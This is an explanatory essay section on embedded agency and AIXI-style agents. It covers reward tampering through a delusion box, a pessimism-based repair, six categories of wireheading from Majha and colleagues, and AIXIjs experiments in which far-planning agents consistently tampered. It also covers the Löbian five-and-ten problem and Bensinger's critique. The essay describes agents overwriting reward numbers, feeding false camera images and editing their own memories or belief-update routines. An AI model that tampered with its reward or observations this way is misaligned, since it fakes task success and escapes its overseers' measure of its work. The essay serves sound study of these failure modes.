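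### When one repair undermines another

Training with pain can protect a dualist agent without removing the boundary, but only while the pain reaches the agent. Suppose a robot has two routes to its charger, and the shorter one runs along the top of some stairs. Its trainers lower its reward whenever it goes near the edge, so it takes the longer route. Once it has programmed the delusion box to show a reward of 1, both routes give the same reward. The robot may remember that the edge used to hurt, but its recent experience is that it no longer does, so it has no reason to avoid the shorter route. An embedded reward seeker would still avoid it, because it would expect a fall to end its supply of reward.

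Another repair changes how the agent plans but leaves its goal and the agent–world boundary as they are. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that judges each plan by the worst result its plausible models predict. Suppose tampering with the reward yields 1 per step under one model, but 0 under a more benign model because it leaves the operators dissatisfied. Work yields 0.6 under both, so the agent chooses work over tampering.

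With ten steps left, an ordinary Bayesian agent gains from a one-step test of tampering if it gives the first model a probability p such that

$$10p+5.4(1-p)>6$$

This holds once p is above about 13%. The pessimistic agent values tampering at 0 for as long as it considers the benign model plausible, so it never runs the test. This protection requires the agent to be uncertain about the reward. In the ten-step world, the robot knows what reward the box gives, so it has no benign model to deter it from tampering.

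Pessimism can also make dogmatic inaction worse. The idle robot stayed idle only if it gave a probability above 5/6 to the world where work ruins all its later rewards. A pessimistic robot would stay idle whenever that world was among the models it counted as plausible, even at a much lower probability.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box and protects its code, even though its goal depends only on its percepts. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence. But it might study a dirty floor without cleaning it. Hibbard objects that the agent's goal and horizon are very specialised, while designers need a method that works for many goals.

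### Six places to tamper

A world-based goal becomes harder to protect once the agent's own parts are in the world. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) start with AIXI and let its actions affect one of its parts at a time. They find six ways to tamper, and which of them benefit the agent depends on what determines the reward.

A cleaning robot could overwrite the reward number or change the rule that computes it. If the rule uses the camera image, the robot could also feed itself a picture of a clean floor, or alter the software that turns scenes into pictures. Basing the reward on the robot's beliefs is meant to prevent this, since covering its camera would not convince the robot that the dirt was gone. But the robot could then edit the memory that records the floor as dirty, or replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one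 that always concludes the floor is clean.

Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian reasoning would have a reason to edit its memory. As with changes to the utility function, the answer seems to depend on whether the robot judges a plan by its future beliefs or its present ones. If the floor is dirty, editing the memory is worth 1 when judged by the future beliefs and 0 when judged by the present ones. The robot with both repairs in the ten-step world judges plans by its present model, so it would not edit its memory.

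Experiments in AIXIjs, a grid-world simulator, tested the four kinds of tampering with rewards and observations on grids from 7 to 20 cells wide. In each test, stepping on a special tile made one of the four changes, such as making every location appear to contain a reward dispenser. Agents with too little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity to tamper, but those that planned far enough ahead tampered consistently.

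The agents knew the grid's layout in advance, except where the real dispenser was, so these tests have the same limit as the earlier AIXIjs demonstration. Majha and colleagues did not simulate tampering with beliefs, which is the case that matters most for a world-based goal.

### A problem that AIXI does not have

The robot with both repairs works because it can compare 6 with 0 and 0. The example gave it those numbers. An agent that is part of the world may have trouble working them out, since its choice is also a fact about the world and it may know in advance what it will choose.

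Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with a choice between a five- and a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own source code and the rules of its world, in which it receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for proofs about how much money each choice would yield and acts on the first useful proof it finds.

An agent that found a proof of the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0" would take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because logic treats an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, this means the statement does have a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five.

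More thinking does not correct this error, and often neither does a little uncertainty. The random universe, with its unreliable prediction about the blue button, was one example. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, an agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits expects bad results from going right, so it keeps going left.

AIXI avoids the difficulty of comparing actions because it treats them as inputs from outside the world. Removing the agent–world boundary therefore fixes one mistake about the computer but creates this difficulty. Making the agent try every action occasionally can help if it faces similar choices often enough, but one of the cleaning robot's actions would smash its computer.

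### One root or several?

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger treats AIXI's goal of maximizing sensed reward as part of the problem with its Cartesian boundary between agent and world. AIXI's hypotheses describe a machine that sends it experiences, and he doubts that an agent that thinks only in these terms can easily have preferences about the world it lives in. He calls AIXI's indifference to that world "preference solipsism".

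In the ten-step world, however, the dualist robot with the real-value goal avoids the box, while the embedded robot with the sensed goal uses it. Bensinger accepts that some Cartesian agents do not tamper and that some non-Cartesian agents do. Alex Mennen has proposed a variant of AIXI with preferences about patterns in the program that runs its environment, and Bensinger expects this to make tampering easier to prevent.

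He still sees two difficulties for such an agent. Its hypotheses leave out some good and bad states of the world, such as damage to its own reasoning, so it cannot have preferences about them. It also might not recognise its camera as the source of its percepts. If it wanted paperclips, it might make the camera show paperclips and believe it had changed reality. The boundary alone does not cause this second mistake, because a dualist agent can find its camera in its model.

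One of Bensinger's readers argued instead that changing the utility function would solve the problem of self-modelling, because an agent whose utility function applied to a model of the world could find itself in that model. The robot that smashes its computer is a counterexample. It can locate the computer in its model and care only about the real floor, yet still expect to keep making choices after the computer is destroyed.

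Another reader attributed the anvil problem to learning by trial and error in a world with traps, tampering to reinforcement learning in general, and only self-modification to dualism. The ten-step world supports him on tampering. He is also right that any learner with a bad enough model could make the same fatal choice as in the anvil problem, but he leaves out that only an embedded robot could infer from facts about its computer that its choices can end.

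Demski and Garrabrant present the problems of embedded agency as parts of one concept and call their complications "very entangled". For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, making its own actions hard to distinguish from those of others. These links are a reason to study the problems together, but they do not show that AIXI's failures have a single cause, since a small agent outside its world can still idle or postpone a reward forever.

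Part of the disagreement is about where the boundary lies. Majha and colleagues call an agent dualistic if its actions can affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if they can also affect its rewards, observations or beliefs. They define wireheading as behaviour that an agent shows only because it is partially embedded. By their definition, AIXI cannot wirehead until some of its parts are exposed to its actions. But Ring and Orseau place the delusion box in the environment, so using it is an ordinary action for an agent like AIXI.

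*Clarifying wireheading terminology* sorts four meanings of "wireheading" by cause. One kind can occur with or without embedding. Another arises when the agent observes only part of the world, which is unavoidable for embedded agents but also common among others. The remaining two require embedding, and one includes directly setting the register that holds the reward. Moving that register from the agent's side of the boundary to the world's side changes how the wireheading is classified, but an agent that wants the number in the register to be high still prefers 1 to 0.6.
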